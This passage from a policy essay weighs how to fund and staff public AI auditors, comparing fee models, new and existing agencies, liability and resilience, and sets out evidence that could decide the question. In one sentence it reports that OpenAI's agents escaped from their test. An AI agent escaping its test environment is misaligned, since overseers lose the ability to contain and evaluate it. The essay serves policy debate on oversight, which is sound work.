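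It would also have to choose what to charge for. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*, the nuclear regulator bills its professional time at $337 an hour, with a reduced rate of $154 for some work on advanced reactors. An AI audit that took 2,000 hours would cost the developer $674,000 at the full rate and $308,000 at the reduced rate. Either bill would be small for Anthropic but large for a start-up, and both companies would have a reason to describe a new model as a minor update to avoid the fee.

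Yearly charges avoid that problem. The FDA sets its drug fees so that applications bring in 20% of the revenue and yearly programme fees the other 80%, according to the Federal Register. An AI regulator with a similar split would still have income in a year with few new models. Developers of free models might pay almost nothing if the yearly fee depended on sales, so the regulator would also need some tax money. Stein and colleagues also recommend a mix of public money and industry fees.

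### A new agency, an existing one or shared experts

Governments organise AI oversight differently. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares eight jurisdictions. Britain relies on its existing sector regulators. The United States relies largely on agencies' existing powers and state laws, and the EU divides enforcement between Brussels and the member states.

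A new agency could set its own pay scales and hiring rules, and would have no older duties to distract it. But it would need a law, a budget and a director before it could examine anything. The EU's experience suggests that even naming an authority can take more than a year, and once named, it may still be unable to test a model. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by mostly Chinese contributors, looked at 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability.

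An office inside an existing body can start sooner, but it inherits that body's rules. The AI Office has to use the Commission's pay scales, and Britain's institute needed special permission to hire quickly. An office may also inherit a conflicting purpose. The American centre, for example, both tests AI and promotes its adoption.

The third option is to leave decisions with the sector regulators and lend them specialists. In 2023 Sitaraman and Eyre, of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposed a US Artificial Intelligence Service for this purpose. Its staff would help agencies use AI and advise them on enforcing existing law. The president could set it up by executive order, without Congress.

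Their model was the US Digital Service, which employed 215 people in January 2022 and could hire technologists on two-year terms, renewable once. A similar programme placed 62 fellows at 25 agencies in 2020, or about two and a half per agency. The government can therefore recruit technical people without building a large agency around them, but it has to spread them thinly.

An executive order is quick to issue, but a president can undo it just as easily. In 2025 the Trump administration turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, which had a different mission. Sitaraman and Eyre also wanted Congress to create a permanent technology administration, which would have been harder to repurpose.

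### The case for a smaller apparatus

Many harms from AI are already illegal. A lender that discriminates breaks the same law whether it uses a machine-learning model or a clerk. Sitaraman and Eyre quote the then-heads of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who both intended to apply their existing powers to AI. The Consumer Product Safety Commission also concluded that products containing AI fall under its authority. If the law already covers the harm, a new corps of auditors might mostly add paperwork.

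Sector regulators also know their fields better than an AI auditor would. Auditors testing a general model can't predict how every hospital will use it, so a check at the hospital may be the most informative.

Liability goes further because it doesn't require the government to foresee the dangers. A developer that has to pay for the damage its model causes has a reason to look for dangers no official has thought of, and it can use its own engineers, who know the model better than any outside auditor. Courts also examine only the cases where something went wrong, instead of every case as an auditor must.

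There are also practical objections to hiring hundreds of auditors now. Cotra warns that nobody yet has settled methods for verifying safety claims, and this applies to public auditors as well as to METR. Without such methods, 900 auditors might write many reports but do very little to improve safety. They would also come from the same small pool of specialists that companies' own safety teams need.

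The most ambitious version of the argument is about resilience, a society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents whatever their source. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a perfect audit of ten developers won't protect a hospital from a criminal who has downloaded a model from an eleventh. Securing the hospital's computers better would protect it whichever model the criminal used, and would also protect it against human hackers.

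Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations change more slowly than the technology, and that this will determine how quickly AI has its effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, rather than to a separate species. On this view, institutions have some time to adapt, and reforming them is a better use of public money than certifying the technology at its source.

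They also point out that caution harms people, as with resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI. A large audit agency could become too cautious in the same way if people blamed it for every harmful model it approved but gave it no credit for the useful ones.

Kapoor and colleagues still say that institutions need serious reforms, and they criticise people who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. Making thousands of hospitals and water companies resilient would probably cost far more than employing 900 auditors, so the "smaller" apparatus is small only in the number of people who examine AI models.

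Staffing figures weaken the argument from existing law. Stein and colleagues reproduce Van Loo's (2019) comparison of the numbers of monitors and lawyers at American agencies. Monitors make up 98% of the combined total at the FDA, 3% at the FTC and 0% at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. So the agencies that would apply general law to AI are mostly set up to bring cases after somebody complains. New York City's hiring law shows how relying on complaints can fail, since rejected applicants seldom know that software judged them.

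Liability also works best for harms that a victim can notice, trace and get compensation for. A developer can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so it has less reason to prevent one. Metcalf and colleagues observed that a company liable for known dangers has a reason not to look for them.

Finally, sector regulators supervise uses of AI, but some dangers arise before a model is put to use. For example, no bank or hospital was involved when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test. This is the best argument for having at least some public auditors with access to the developers, but it supports a specialised team more clearly than an agency of thousands.

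### Evidence that would decide the question

The disagreement is partly about facts that a government could collect, such as whether public auditors find serious faults that companies and private reviewers have missed. If 40 major models came out in a year, the government could pick 10 at random for a full public audit and check only the developers' reports for the other 30. At the experts' lowest estimate, the 10 audits would take 36 people.

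Finding serious new faults in six of the ten models would be a strong reason to hire more auditors. Finding none would be less conclusive. Even if 10 of the 40 models had such faults, a random sample of ten would include none of them about once in 28 times. The government would have to repeat the exercise for several years, or plant known faults in test models to see whether its auditors catch them.

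Knowing where the harm comes from would also help. If most serious incidents start inside frontier companies or with models they have just released, auditors at those companies can prevent them. But if most involve downloaded models or careless employers, the money should go to resilience and sector regulators instead. Few governments could currently tell which is true. Fewer than 30% of the countries in the World Internet Conference's report had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

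Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models. If agents start to pass these tests, developers could produce dangerous abilities faster than hospitals and courts can adapt, and the argument that institutions have time would be much weaker.

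Collecting all this also takes time. Dario Amodei has defended starting with transparency laws because they would give policymakers evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that this is dangerously slow if powerful AI is only a year or two away, as Amodei expects. A government that accepts the objection would have to hire before the evidence is complete. It could limit the harm from a mistake by using fixed-term contracts and recording the hours each audit takes, so that the next estimate doesn't have to start from revenue.
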